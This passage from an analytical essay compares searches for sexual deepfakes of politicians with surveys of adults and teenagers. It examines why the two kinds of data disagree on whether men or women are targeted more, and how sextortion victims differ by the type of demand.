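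Shultz reports an odds ratio of 33 after adjusting for age, migration background as guessed from the name, seniority, political leaning and national law. The unadjusted ratio can be rebuilt from the published figures. Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, gives the prevalence as 7.3% for women and 0.2% for men. Since 138 is 7.3% of about 1,890, there were roughly 1,890 women and 3,982 men. The crude odds ratio is then:

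**(138 ÷ 1,752) ÷ (9 ÷ 3,973) ≈ 35**

The adjustments barely change the result, so differences in age or seniority between male and female members do not explain the gap. The rate ratio is about 32, close to the newspapers' claim that women were "33 times" more likely to be affected. All of these ratios depend heavily on a count of nine men, so they are imprecise. The 95% interval around the crude odds ratio runs from about 18 to 68.

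The choice of websites could have exaggerated the gap. A search that deliberately includes sites for covert pictures of women will find more women, and the list may be missing sites with sexual fakes of men. But for men to have the same prevalence as women, about 291 men would have to be affected, which means the search found nine and missed 282. For a tenfold gap, 29 men would have to be affected, and the search would have missed 20. Missing 20 is conceivable, so a better list of sites might well reduce the ratio, but it is very hard to see how one could eliminate the gap.

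A more serious weakness is that Shultz counts members who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Rochel's *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the search found fake images or videos directly in only 38 cases. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that many of the others appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's name, photograph and biography beside links to nudifying tools. Some of these pages also rate women's bodies. Other members appeared only in leftover search records. In those cases an image may have been deleted, or may never have existed because a site had used the politician's name to attract visitors.

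The narrower definition lowers women's prevalence from one in 14 to about one in 50 but does not reduce the gap between women and men. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search records whose content Shultz could not find, so at most one of the 38 members with live depictions was a man. The odds ratio is around 80 or higher, but its exact value means little because so few men were depicted. Fewer than ten of the depictions may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software.

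Names can also produce false matches. When Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, seven matched, all because they happened to belong to real adult performers. That 7% is well above the 2.5% of real legislators he linked to deepfake material, so the count depends on his having recognised and removed such coincidences. Any he missed would probably have added more women than men, since these sites name far more female performers. The depictions and gateway pages are less prone to this error because a researcher can compare the portrait or biography with the real politician's.

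Later in the year, Agora repeated the search for the 720 members of the European Parliament, using 200 websites. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) linked 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men to deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, had live depictions. Gateway pages named 22 members, and a member could fall into several categories. The higher prevalence than in the first search does not show that members of the European Parliament are in more danger than national politicians, because the second search covered more websites.

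The largest ratio comes from the US study that preceded both. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank, searched 11 deepfake sites for members of Congress and found material about 25 women and one man. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* reports that women were 70 times more likely than men to be targeted.

| | EU national parliaments | European Parliament | US Congress |
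|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,872 | 720 | About 535 |
| Women affected | 138 | 46 | 25 |
| Men affected | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Prevalence among women | 7.3% | About 17% | Nearly 16% |
| Crude rate ratio | 32 | About 18 | About 61 |
| Crude odds ratio | 35 | About 22 | About 72 |

The "70 times" figure is close to the odds ratio and somewhat above the rate ratio, so the headline probably gave an odds ratio without labeling it. One more affected man would have halved it. The study also reported more than 35,000 items, an average of well over 1,000 per affected member. The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* calls these "instances" of content, while The Markup calls them "mentions". One video listed on several pages of a site could produce several mentions, so the number is a weak guide to how many separate images exist.

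Gender is the only characteristic that predicts exposure in all of these studies. Younger members of Congress were more likely to be affected, and in the 27 national parliaments, women who were ministers or party leaders faced a higher risk than their junior colleagues. An earlier blog post by Shultz, also titled *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, gave preliminary results for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, in which age and seniority predicted little. Legislators in that sample were less likely to appear in sexual deepfakes if their country had a specific law against them, but the larger study found no such difference. Most countries had so few affected members that a handful of cases can create or remove a national pattern.

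Legislators are unusual victims because their portraits have to be public, their names are easy to search for, and the people who target them often have political motives. A schoolteacher whose former pupil has made a fake of her would turn up in a search like this only if he had posted it under her name. If he kept it on his phone or shared it in a private chat, researchers could count her only by asking her.

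## What adults report, and why it conflicts with the image counts

Surveys of adults conflict with the image counts on gender. Men are about as likely as women to say that someone has abused them with intimate images, and more likely to say that the images were fakes. The surveys count people rather than images, so both kinds of evidence could be right, but only if the average female victim appears in dozens of times as many fakes as the average male victim. Otherwise, the surveys miss many female victims or include many men who weren't victims.

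### Ten countries in 2023

Umbach and colleagues surveyed their 16,693 adults in mid-2023 through YouGov, a polling company with standing panels of respondents. YouGov filled quotas for age, gender and region in each country, and the researchers weighted the answers to match census figures. Respondents said whether anyone had done any of five things without their permission since they turned 18. The researchers kept the wording neutral so that people would also report events they had not found harmful.

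| What someone did | Women | Men | Women's risk ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way | 6.6% | 9.4% | 0.70 |
| Photographed or filmed them | 13.9% | 14.5% | 0.97 |
| Stole an intimate image | 8.2% | 11.3% | 0.73 |
| Threatened to share one | 14.5% | 15.7% | 0.86 |
| Shared one | 12.2% | 12.4% | 0.99 |
| At least one of these | 22.3% | 22.7% | About 1 |

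The women's figure for threats is probably an error, because it is identical to the figure for all respondents, and a ratio of 0.86 would put women at about 13.5%. Only 93 respondents identified as non-binary, too few for a separate estimate.

Earlier surveys had mixed findings on gender. Umbach and colleagues cite two national surveys, one American and one Australian, in which more women than men said someone had shared their images. Umbach and colleagues suggest that a recent rise in the extortion of men may explain the change. Powell, Scott and colleagues surveyed 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, of whom 37.7% had experienced some form of image-based abuse since the age of 16. Age, sexuality and disability predicted who had been a victim, but gender did not. The findings on altered images are more consistent, and an earlier study that Umbach and colleagues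 cite also found higher rates among men.

In the ten-country survey, a higher share of men than women reported abuse in eight countries, but the difference was statistically significant only in Belgium (18.4% of men and 13.4% of women). The rates were level in Spain. In South Korea, more women than men reported abuse (24.0% and 13.6%, a rate ratio of 1.77). The Korean result needs some caution because an unusually high proportion of respondents there said they were bisexual. Umbach and colleagues take this as a sign that the people who agreed to take part were not typical, which may have affected the gender gap. They also found that neither of two international gender equality rankings predicted the countries' overall rates.

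Age made a larger difference than gender. About 33% of adults under 35 reported abuse, compared with 19.7% of those aged 35 to 49 and about 13.5% of older people. The gap in yearly risk must be even wider, because older respondents had more adult years to report on.

### How the wording changes the answer

The share of people who report a fake sexual image of themselves depends heavily on the question. In the 2025 paper, 8.0% of respondents said that someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 1.2% said someone had created deepfake pornography of them. Both figures come from the same survey, as the two papers describe the same ten countries and 16,693 respondents, with the same average age (46.0) and median completion time (18.2 minutes).

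Two follow-up questions account for the difference. The survey asked people who had reported an altered image whether it was a video, and those who said yes whether the video was a deepfake. The 1.2% figure counts only people who answered yes to both. It excludes a woman whose colleague ran her holiday photograph through a nudifying tool, because the result was a still image, and anyone who was unsure how a video had been made. The 1.2% figure is therefore too narrow a measure of the prevalence of synthetic intimate images, and the 8.0% figure is too broad because it includes images edited by hand in Photoshop. When the 2024 paper added people who said that someone had shared a deepfake video of them or threatened to, the total came to 2.2%.

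The gender gap was also wider on the narrower question. Men were 1.4 times as likely as women to report an altered image, but 2.2 times as likely to report that someone had created a deepfake video of them (1.6% against 0.7%). About 17% of the men who reported an altered image said it was a deepfake video, compared with about 11% of the women. Abusers may have used video more often against men, but men were also almost twice as likely as women to call themselves "quite familiar" with deepfake pornography, and people who know the technology are more likely to recognise a deepfake, or to assume that they are seeing one.

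### Three countries in 2026

Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports a newer study led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University. Of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 7% had experienced at least one form of AI-generated image abuse since turning 18. The rate was 10.2% for men and 3.8% for women, a ratio of 2.7, though women described worse effects. With roughly 3,600 respondents of each gender, sampling error before adjusting for weighting is about one percentage point for men and 0.6 for women, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

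The 2.2% figure covers only videos, and the two surveys used different panels and mostly different countries, so the rise to 7% does not mean that the abuse tripled in three years. Australia took part in both surveys, and its rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7%, but some of that increase must come from the later survey's broader question.

*AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (The Queenslander, 2026) adds that Google helped fund the study, which draws on the same dataset as earlier papers. One of these, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026), had appeared by February 2026, so the respondents almost certainly answered before people began using Grok to undress images of women in public replies. *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) analysed answers from 7,231 respondents in the same three countries, apparently the same people,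 and found that they knew little about the technology, so many of the victims may have been guessing when they said that an image was made with AI.

### Fifty-one images for every one

The burden formula shows how far apart the surveys and the image counts are. If a population has equal numbers of men and women, the number of images of women for every image of a man is:

**(p₁ × k₁) ÷ (p₂ × k₂)**

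Here p₁ and p₂ are the prevalence among women and men, and k₁ and k₂ are the average number of images per victim. In Bouchaud and Semenzin's log of requests on Hugging Face, 95% of requests to sexualise someone in an uploaded picture were aimed at women, or 19 for every one aimed at a man. With p₁ at 3.8% and p₂ at 10.2%, k₁ ÷ k₂ must equal 19 × 10.2 ÷ 3.8 = 51. The average female victim would have to appear in 51 times as many images as the average male victim.

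Other counts give other multiples. The table treats each request, model or video as if it were one image.

| Count | Women's share | Women for every man | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images showing minimal attire | 81% | 4.3 | 11 |
| Requests on an online marketplace | 90% | 9.3 | 25 |
| Sexualising requests on Hugging Face | 95% | 19 | 51 |
| Downloadable models of real people | 96% | 24 | 64 |
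| Videos on sexual deepfake sites | 99% | 99 | 266 |

Fakes of celebrities explain part of the conflict between what adults report and the image counts. There may be thousands of fakes of one actress, who is unlikely to be on a survey panel. Umbach and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason their results differ from the early finding that nearly all deepfake videos were pornographic and showed women. It is a good explanation for the bottom row of the table, where the multiple is largest.

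Famous women do not explain the difference in the Hugging Face log, where only 39 of the 1,081 submissions involved a recognisable person. Even if all 39 were requests to sexualise a famous woman, removing them would lower women's share only from 95% to 94.6%. Ordinary women would have to account for nearly all of the 51-fold difference in images per victim. Some difference is likely, because a man who makes fakes for his own arousal has a reason to keep making them, whereas someone playing a joke on a friend needs only one. Five times as many images per woman would not be surprising, and perhaps ten times would not be either. But with a 51-fold difference, if the average male victim appeared in two images, the average female victim would appear in 102.

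### Victims who never find out

A survey can count only victims who know they are victims. Umbach and colleagues warn that women may be less likely to find out, for example when men share intimate pictures with each other to bond or boast. Someone who makes a fake for private use also has good reason to keep it secret. By contrast, someone who uses a picture as a threat has to tell the victim about it, and most jokes at a man's expense only work if he sees the picture.

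Differences in awareness could easily hide a higher rate among women. If every male victim knew and only one female victim in three did, the true rates would be 10.2% for men and 11.4% for women. But differences in awareness alone cannot explain why women account for 95% of the images. Even if every woman in the three countries were a victim and only 3.8% knew, women would account for at most 100 ÷ 110.2, or 91%, of the images, assuming one image per victim. A 95% share would require 194% of women to be victims, and an even higher percentage if some male victims were also unaware.

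The searches for images of legislators did not depend on what the members knew, and they found that the share of women depicted was between 18 and 61 times the share of men. Those ratios don't apply to everyone else, but they show that the gender pattern found in surveys can reverse when researchers search for the images instead of asking people about them.

### Threats and creation in one figure

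The rates of 10.2% for men and 3.8% for women include both people who appear in a synthetic image and people who only received a threat. If extortionists threaten mainly men, some of the gap would come from men who appear in no image. For this to explain the whole gap, about 63% of male victims would have to have received only a threat, even if no female victims had.

The 2023 answers make that unlikely because respondents reported each act separately. Men reported more deepfake videos on the question about creation alone, with a slightly wider gap than for threats (rate ratios of 2.2 and 1.9). For sharing, the rates were 1.5% and 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

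Extortion could still help explain the conflict, because an extortionist who has made a fake of someone has little reason to publish it while the victim might still pay. In the 2024 paper, Umbach and colleagues suggest that such images may never appear online, in which case counts of public websites would miss many of the men. A log of requests should be less affected, since the extortionist has to make the picture somewhere. But an organised gang probably has its own software and would not need a free demo on Hugging Face, so even the log could miss some of these cases.

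### False answers

Some respondents misread a question, click through without reading or answer yes as a joke. When the true rate is low, a few such people can make up much of the total. If t is the true prevalence among victims who know, and f is the proportion of everyone else who wrongly answer yes, then:

**reported prevalence = t + (1 − t)f**

If the true figure were 3% for both genders, f would have to be 7.4% for men and 0.8% for women to produce the published results. About 71% of the men and 21% of the women who reported abuse would then be wrong.

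If men and women make such mistakes equally often, correcting for them widens the gap. If f were 2% for both, the true rates would be 8.4% for men and 1.8% for women, and the ratio would rise from 2.7 to 4.6. False answers can help reconcile the surveys with the image counts only if they are much more common among men.

Unlike unawareness, false answers could in principle explain the whole conflict. If each victim appeared in one image and all the women's answers were correct, true prevalence among men would have to be 0.2%, and about 10% of men would have answered wrongly. The 2023 data suggest that there were too few deliberate jokers to account for this many wrong answers. Only 1.6% of men said yes to all three questions about the creation of a deepfake video. Someone determined to mislead the researchers could easily have said yes to all three, so persistent jokers probably made up no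 more than 1.6% of the men in that panel. Most of the other wrong answers would have to come from carelessness or misunderstanding. YouGov removed bots and people who answered too fast, and checked written comments by hand, but these checks would not catch a man who read the question at normal speed and misunderstood it.

In the 2023 survey, men's reported rates were about three percentage points higher than women's for altered and stolen images, but less than one point higher for filming and sharing. If men were simply readier to answer yes, the gap should be similar on all five questions, so the uneven gaps seem to count against that explanation. Men could still be readier to answer yes if women's true rates of being filmed and having images shared were higher than men's, as the two older national surveys found for sharing.

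Some answers may be accurate without describing what most people would call abuse. Men in the 2023 survey were more likely than women to say they were fine with what had happened, or found it funny or flattering. One Australian man explained, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh." A man whose friend pastes his face onto a stripper's body for a birthday card answers truthfully if he says yes to the question about altered images. Removing his answer as false would be a mistake, but researchers who want to measure harm would also have to ask how he felt.

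### Panels, populations and dates

People who join survey panels may differ from everyone else, and victims may avoid a survey about what happened to them. The introduction to the 2023 survey described the topic and let people leave. If women's true rate in the 2026 survey were 10.2%, the same as men's, female victims would have to have been about one third as likely to take part as other women to produce the reported 3.8%. That could happen with a painful subject, but the 2023 completion rates show little sign of it. Men reported more abuse than women both in Australia, which had the highest completion rate (89%), and in Belgium, which had the lowest (71%). However, completion rates don't account for people who saw the invitation and ignored it.

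A survey of Australian teenagers by a different research group makes it less likely that the male excess comes from one unusual panel. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* describes its sample of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 as nationally representative. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that girls had experienced more online sexual abuse overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be targeted when AI was involved. This survey also relied on what victims knew and chose to report, so it does little to rule out unaware victims or false answers.

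The surveys and the image counts also cover different places. Requests to the Hugging Face demos came in 33 languages, while the 2026 survey covered three English-speaking countries. The gender pattern can differ between countries, but even South Korea's ratio is far too small to explain the image counts. If women everywhere were 1.77 times as likely as men to be victims, as in South Korea, they would make up 64% of victims.

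The sources also cover different periods. The survey covered respondents' entire adult lives up to some point before February 2026, whereas the Hugging Face log covered one week and the Grok samples a few days. If tools for undressing women spread quickly after the survey ended, the next survey should find a higher rate among women. But the ratio would have to change enormously to go from 2.7 male victims for each female victim to 19 female victims for each male victim.

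### What makers and viewers report

The 2026 research team also asked respondents what they had done to others, and Hedrih (2026) summarises the results in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Of the 7,231 respondents, 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without permission. A further 1.4% said they had used altered images made without AI, and 0.3% said they had made threats about altered images that did not exist. The rate for AI-generated images was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The simple average of these rates is 4.1%, not 3.2%, so the researchers must have weighted the countries by population. The combined figure therefore mostly describes Americans, as the victim figures from the same dataset probably do.

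Men and younger people were more likely to report doing this. In the 2023 survey, 1.5% of men and 0.6% of women reported creating deepfake videos, which would make about 70% of the creators male. Bouchaud estimated that about 83% of the people asking Grok for images were men. The two figures would be consistent if male creators each made about twice as many images as female creators, although X may also have more male than female users.

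People who created images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and people who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. About 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of creators and 20% of sharers said they did it for money. The most common targets were current and former sexual partners.

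More of the sharers said they had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%), which agrees with what victims report but conflicts with the image counts. The group is small, because 3.2% of 7,231 is about 230 people and only some of them had shared anything. Still, the result suggests how the surveys and the image counts could both be largely right. If people usually make fakes of men as jokes to share with friends, the man in the picture will probably see it. If they usually make fakes of women to look at alone, there will be more of those images and fewer of the women will know about them.

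The same false answers could distort these results, however. A respondent who carelessly ticks yes to every question is wrongly counted as both a victim and a perpetrator. Powell and colleagues found that people who reported committing image-based abuse were also more likely to report suffering it. Some of this overlap is presumably real, since friends may make fakes of each other and former partners may retaliate, but careless ticking would produce the same correlation.

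Viewing is much more common than making. In the 2026 survey, 18% of respondents (29% of men and 8% of women) said they had deliberately looked at AI-generated sexual images of celebrities, influencers or ordinary people. The most common reason was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification. Men were more likely to feel amused or aroused, and women to feel empathy for the person shown or disgust at the creator. In 2023, 9.9% of men and 2.8% of women had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities. The two years' figures can't be compared, because the 2023 survey asked this only of the 28% of respondents who already knew something about deepfakes. In both years, though, men were about three and a half times as likely as women to have viewed this material. If most of these men were looking for pictures of women, the viewing figures fit the image counts better than they fit victims' reports.

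### Several causes at once

None of these explanations is convincing alone, but moderate versions of them can combine. The next table starts with the published rates and adds two assumptions. The first is that the false-answer rates are those calculated above, 7.4% for men and 0.8% for women. The second is that 60% of male victims and 20% of female victims know about the images. Nobody has measured either pair of numbers. The last two columns show how many times as many images the average female victim would need as the average male victim to match the Hugging Face share of 95% or the Grok share of 81%.

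| Assumption | Men targeted | Women targeted | Multiple for 95% | Multiple for 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct, all victims aware | 10.2% | 3.8% | 51 | 11 |
| False answers only | 3.0% | 3.0% | 19 | 4.3 |
| Unaware victims only | 17.0% | 19.0% | 17 | 3.8 |
| Both | 5.0% | 15.0% | 6.3 | 1.4 |

With both assumptions, the required difference in images per victim becomes quite believable. The 15% figure for women is the weak point of the last row. The search of the EU's national parliaments linked only 7.3% of female members to sexual deepfake material and found an actual image or video of far fewer. However, the search could not cover private files, and a politician may be less at risk from classmates and former boyfriends than a 20-year-old woman is.

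The figures are much harder to reconcile if none of the answers are false. If men's 10.2% is correct and the average female victim appears in six times as many images as the average male victim, at least 32% of women would have to be victims for women's share of the images to reach 95%. That seems too high for a survey that ended before nudifying tools reached their largest audience. The 10.2% therefore probably overstates how many men appear in synthetic sexual images, either because some answers were wrong or because it includes men who only received a threat. Men's answers are easier to reconcile with Grok's 81%, though that figure includes bikini pictures and does not account for consent.

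The surveys therefore give good evidence that many men are targeted, but poor evidence that men are targeted more often than women. The image counts cannot establish which sex is targeted more often, because they do not show how many women appear in the images.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The false-answer rate would be the easiest to measure. Researchers could add a question about something that cannot have happened, such as abuse involving an app that does not exist. If 7.4% of men and 0.8% of women answer falsely, a survey of 1,000 men and 1,000 women should produce about 74 male and eight female reports of the imaginary app. If men and women reported it in similar numbers, false answers could not account for the male excess. A short follow-up interview with each person who reported abuse would also help separate mistakes from pranks and threats.

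To measure awareness, researchers have to search for images of people and ask the same people what they know. Legislators would be a practical group to start with, since Shultz has already searched for thousands of them. Researchers could use a confidential questionnaire to ask members of the same parliaments whether they knew of any sexual fakes of themselves. For the general population, volunteers could agree to a search for their faces on known sites. This search would need strict privacy controls and would miss any images on private phones.

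Companies that run image tools could measure the number of images per victim by grouping uploaded photographs that show the same face. They could then report how many different women and men appeared in abusive requests, and how often each person appeared. They would not need to identify anyone, although face matching is intrusive even without names. If the average woman appeared in three times as many requests as the average man, repetition would explain only a small part of the conflict.

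Breaking down the 2026 answers by act, number of incidents and the victim's relationship to the perpetrator would show how much threats from strangers contribute to men's 10.2%. Umbach and colleagues recommend dealing with panel bias by adding questions on image-based abuse to official surveys, such as the US National Crime Victimization Survey, or to a broader study of online harms. A woman who would avoid a questionnaire about sexual images might still answer one about crime. If such a survey asked only about the previous 12 months, researchers could compare the results with image counts from the same country and year.

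## Sextortion: different demands, different victims

Surveys of adults usually ask a single question about threats, whatever the demand, even though the demand has a large effect on who the victims are. In two recent surveys of young people, males were about twice as likely as females to have faced a demand for money, while females were two to four times as likely as males to have faced a demand for more sexual images. An organisation that receives mainly reports of demands for money will therefore see mostly male victims, and one that receives mainly reports of demands for images will see mostly girls and women.

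### What extortionists want

The offender in financial sextortion is usually a stranger. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* describes the form that brings most male clients to the helpline, which supports adults in the UK. Someone approaches the victim online, the conversation soon turns sexual, and the two move to a video call. The offender secretly records the call and copies the victim's list of friends or followers, then threatens to send them the recording unless the victim pays, sometimes demanding thousands of pounds. Mortimer attributes these cases to overseas gangs, often in the Philippines or Nigeria. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes a similar crime against teenage boys, in which offenders use fake accounts to obtain a nude picture and then immediately demand money.

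Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 for *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*. They found that 62% of male victims had received a threat within a day of first contact, compared with 37% of female victims.

Offenders who want images or sex use one picture to extort another. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 by the US child-safety charity Thorn, found that 43% of female victims had faced a demand for more images and 39% a demand to meet in person. About 23% of female victims and 11% of male victims sent more images. Victims who were 13 to 15 at the time were the most likely to face demands for images (46%), while those aged 16 or 17 were the most likely to face demands for money (29%).

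A partner or former partner may already have an intimate image that the victim shared willingly. According to RMIT University's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*, such offenders may want the victim to stay in the relationship, have unwanted sex, give up custody of children or not seek a protective order. In the ten-country survey of adults, victims named current and former partners more often than any other kind of perpetrator. Partners were less prominent in Thorn's survey of young people, where about 27% of victims appear to have named a current or former partner, based on combining the figures for perpetrators known offline and those known only online. Male and female victims in that survey were about equally likely to face a demand to stay in or return to a relationship (23% and 21%).

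Extortionists who know the victim offline are more likely to carry out their threats. In Thorn's survey, 33% of victims who knew the extortionist offline said the person had carried out the threat, compared with 8% of those who knew the person only online. A former boyfriend, for example, knows which relatives and classmates to tell and may be able to follow the victim home.

In sadistic sextortion, the offender wants the victim to suffer. NCMEC describes violent online groups that seek out vulnerable children and push them to injure themselves or others, or to sexually exploit other children. Its annual figures don't divide these victims by sex or sexuality. Thorn found that 9% of victims had faced a demand to hurt themselves, including 18% of LGBTQ+ victims and 6% of others. Organised groups of strangers cannot account for all of these cases, and some of the offenders are probably classmates.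 Victims reported the demand slightly more often when they knew the extortionist offline (11%) than when they didn't (8%), and twice as often when they thought the extortionist was a minor (14%) as when they thought it was an adult (7%).

### What the surveys found

Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, found that 14.5% of adults in the ten-country survey had experienced a threat, including 15.7% of men and 13.2% of women. Henry estimates men's risk at 1.17 times women's. The 13.2% replaces a misprint in Umbach and colleagues (2025).

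Younger adults were more likely to report a threat, and LGBTQ+ respondents were 2.07 times as likely as others to report one. Henry suggests that some offenders use the images to threaten to out LGBTQ+ people. The survey question covered any threat to show an image, so it also counted threats made without a demand, such as those from an angry former partner.

The results for South Korea look doubtful. RMIT University reports that 19.1% of South Korean women said someone had threatened them, and that 15.2% said they had both received and made such threats. If both figures refer to the same kind of threat, about 80% of the women threatened had also made threats. The equivalent figure across all ten countries was about 28%. Henry suggests that people may retaliate in kind, but careless answers seem at least as likely an explanation for South Korea's high figure. These doubts also weaken the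 evidence from the only country where women clearly reported more image-based abuse than men.

Thorn and Wolbers et al. both asked about threats intended to make the victim do something, but Thorn asked only about experiences before the age of 18.

| | Thorn, United States | Wolbers and colleagues, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 24% | 11.3% |
| Male | 20% | 10.1% |
| Female | 26% | 12.1% |
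| LGBTQ+ (US) or sexually diverse (Australia) | 38% | 16.0% |
| Other respondents | 21% | 10.4% |

The overall rates are less reliable than the comparisons within each survey. A year earlier, Thorn had found a rate of 6% among children aged 9 to 17. The newer sample was older, and Thorn thinks the crime has become more common, but it also notes that the earlier survey asked this question at the end, when respondents may have been paying less attention.

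The Australian gender gap is small enough to be due to chance. In the American survey, most of the gap comes from respondents aged 18 to 20, among whom 36% of women and 24% of men said someone had extorted them when they were minors. Among those aged 13 to 17, the rates were 21% for girls and 19% for boys. One possible reason is that the older group spent more of their teenage years before the rise in financial sextortion, which Thorn dates to about late 2021.

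The Australian data also suggest a recent shift towards male victims. Wolbers and colleagues report that 41.5% of male victims and 19.1% of female victims had experienced sextortion in the previous 12 months, which works out to 4.2% of all males surveyed and 2.3% of all females. Females were slightly more likely than males to have ever been victims, but males were 1.8 times as likely to have been victims in the past year. This is partly because girls were younger when it first happened (14.6 on average, against 15.4), so more of their experiences fell outside the 12 months. Both surveys are consistent with a growing number of male victims, but neither followed the same people over time.

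Multiplying each group's overall prevalence by the proportion of its victims who faced a given demand shows how different the risks are:

| Demand | Males | Females | Males' risk ÷ females' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, United States | 7.2% | 3.4% | 2.1 |
| Money or something else of value, Australia | 8.0% | 4.1% | 2.0 |
| More images, United States | 5.8% | 11.2% | 0.5 |
| More images, Australia | 1.8% | 7.2% | 0.26 |

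Each percentage is based on about 15 to 80 victims, so the ratios are approximate. Thorn asked victims only about their first experience, so it may have missed different demands in later ones. Still, both surveys found a similar ratio for money demands and a female majority among victims who faced demands for images. A single rate for all sextortion hides both gaps because they partly cancel out.

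### Reports to helplines and police

Wolbers and colleagues cite tipline data in which boys made 90% to 100% of the sextortion reports, and surveys of victims in which 77% to 91% were girls. The oldest of those surveys dates from 2018, before the recent rise in financial sextortion, but changes over time explain only part of the difference between the tipline and survey figures.

The 2025 figures come from services with different users:

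| Organisation | Whose cases it receives | Sextortion reports in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | People of any age who complain about internet crime | More than 75,000 |
| NCMEC | Children, mostly through reports from online platforms | More than 80,000, including over 50,000 about money |
| Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) | UK children who ask for help removing images | More than a third of 1,175 confirmed reports |
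| Revenge Porn Helpline | UK adults who ask for help | 1,059 about money |

These numbers should not be added together. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says that IC3 passed more than 5,700 of its submissions to NCMEC, so some cases appear in both totals. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026) describes a service for children with nude or sexual images of themselves, so its data are poorly suited to measuring threats about images that do not exist.

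In the clearest breakdown by gender, from the Revenge Porn Helpline, men made up 94% of clients who sought advice about financial sextortion. This figure probably excludes clients of unknown gender, because Mortimer also reports that 53.3% of the 1,615 male clients came about this problem. That is 861 men, or 81% of all 1,059 cases. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report*, about 85% of the 127 helpline clients studied were men.

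Women made most of the reports of other threats to share images to the same helpline. About 223 of its 1,890 female clients (almost 12%) reported one. Mortimer's text gives the equivalent figure for men as 5%, but a chart gives 1.7%, so women made up either 73% or 89% of these cases. Among female clients who could identify the perpetrator, 53.2% named a current or former partner, while 79% of male clients named a criminal gang. Since one organisation received both kinds of report, the sex ratio evidently depends heavily on what the perpetrator demands, even if men and women differ in their willingness to ask for help.

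Willingness to report would have to differ greatly between men and women to explain why the helpline's share of men is so much higher than the surveys suggest. If men are twice as likely as women to face a demand for money, as the surveys of young people found, they should make up about 67% of victims. To reach the helpline's 94%, male victims would have to be nearly eight times as likely as female victims to contact it. In Thorn's survey, 16% of male victims and 11% of female victims had told the police, a ratio of about 1.5. That survey covers every kind of demand and a different age group from the helpline's, but the ratio is far below eight.

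Different definitions probably explain much of the rest. The helpline uses "financially motivated sexual extortion" to mean an organised scam, whereas the surveys count any demand for money, including one from a former boyfriend. The helpline also serves only adults, and gangs may focus more on men once their targets have bank accounts and jobs.

Where victims seek help also varies with the offender. Thorn found that 25% of victims who knew the extortionist offline told their school, compared with 6% of those who knew the person only online. A school may deal with a threatening boyfriend without contacting a national tipline. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 30.9% of victims of any image-based abuse had neither reported it nor told anyone.

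Most of NCMEC's sextortion reports come from platforms, so its figures also reflect what those companies can detect. Wolbers and colleagues suggest that platforms look for accounts that contact many young people at once, or for many new accounts created on one device. These signals work well for detecting gangs but are unlikely to reveal a 16-year-old who threatens one former girlfriend. NCMEC says that 94% of sextortion reports from the public come from the child or a parent, among reports where the reporter's relationship to the victim is known.

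The FBI publishes its sextortion complaints by age but not by sex. Of the 64,283 complainants who gave an age, 34% were in their twenties and 18% were under 20. Dividing losses by complaints gives an average loss of about $2,430 for people aged 60 or over and $115 for those under 20. These averages include people who paid nothing, and they are a poor measure of the harm to a teenager who has no money to send.

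Trends in these reports are hard to interpret. NCMEC received 37% more reports of financial sextortion per day in 2025 than in 2024, while the Revenge Porn Helpline's cases fell from 1,163 to 1,059. Teenagers in the United States may face a growing risk while British adults become more wary. But NCMEC's increase may also reflect a US law passed in 2024 that requires platforms to report the online enticement of children, the category in which NCMEC counts sextortion.

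Reports of sadistic exploitation show the same problem. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* counted 508 reports in the first half of 2024 and 1,093 in the first half of 2025, and the total for 2025 passed 3,000. NCMEC says better reporting by companies accounts for most of the annual increase.

### Self-harm and deaths

NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after financial sextortion. This count is a minimum, because a family may never learn about the threats, especially if the boy deleted the messages. It also can't be used to compare the danger to boys and girls, because it would leave out a girl who killed herself after months of sexual coercion by a boyfriend.

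In Thorn's survey, about 15% of victims across all kinds of demand said they had physically hurt themselves in response to what happened. Only 9% had faced a demand to hurt themselves, so at least two in five of those who hurt themselves did so without the extortionist telling them to. They were presumably reacting to fear or shame.

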